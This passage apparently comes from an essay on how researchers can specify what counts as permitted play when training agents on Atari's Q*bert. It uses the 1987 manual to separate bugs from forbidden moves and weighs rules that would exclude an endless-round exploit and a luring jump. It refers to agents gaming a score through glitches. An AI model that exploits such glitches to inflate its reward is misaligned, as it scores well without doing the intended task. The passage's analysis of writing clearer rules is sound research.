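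A written text can indicate whether something is a bug without settling whether it may be used. According to Atari's 1987 manual, players lose a Q\*bert if they "accidentally jump off the pyramid", and another passage makes no exception for deliberate jumps. A jump without that loss is therefore almost certainly a bug. But the manual only describes what should happen after a jump. It doesn't forbid jumping or specify which points a researcher should count.

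The Laboratorium suggests stating unclear permissions in words, because code is a poor way to tell people what they may do. Before training begins, researchers could set a rule that points earned after the pyramid is complete do not count, apart from the normal bonus. This would exclude the endless round without mentioning bugs, but it would not exclude the luring jump. A general rule against glitches would cover both, but somebody would have to keep a list of what counts as a glitch, as the scoreboard does.
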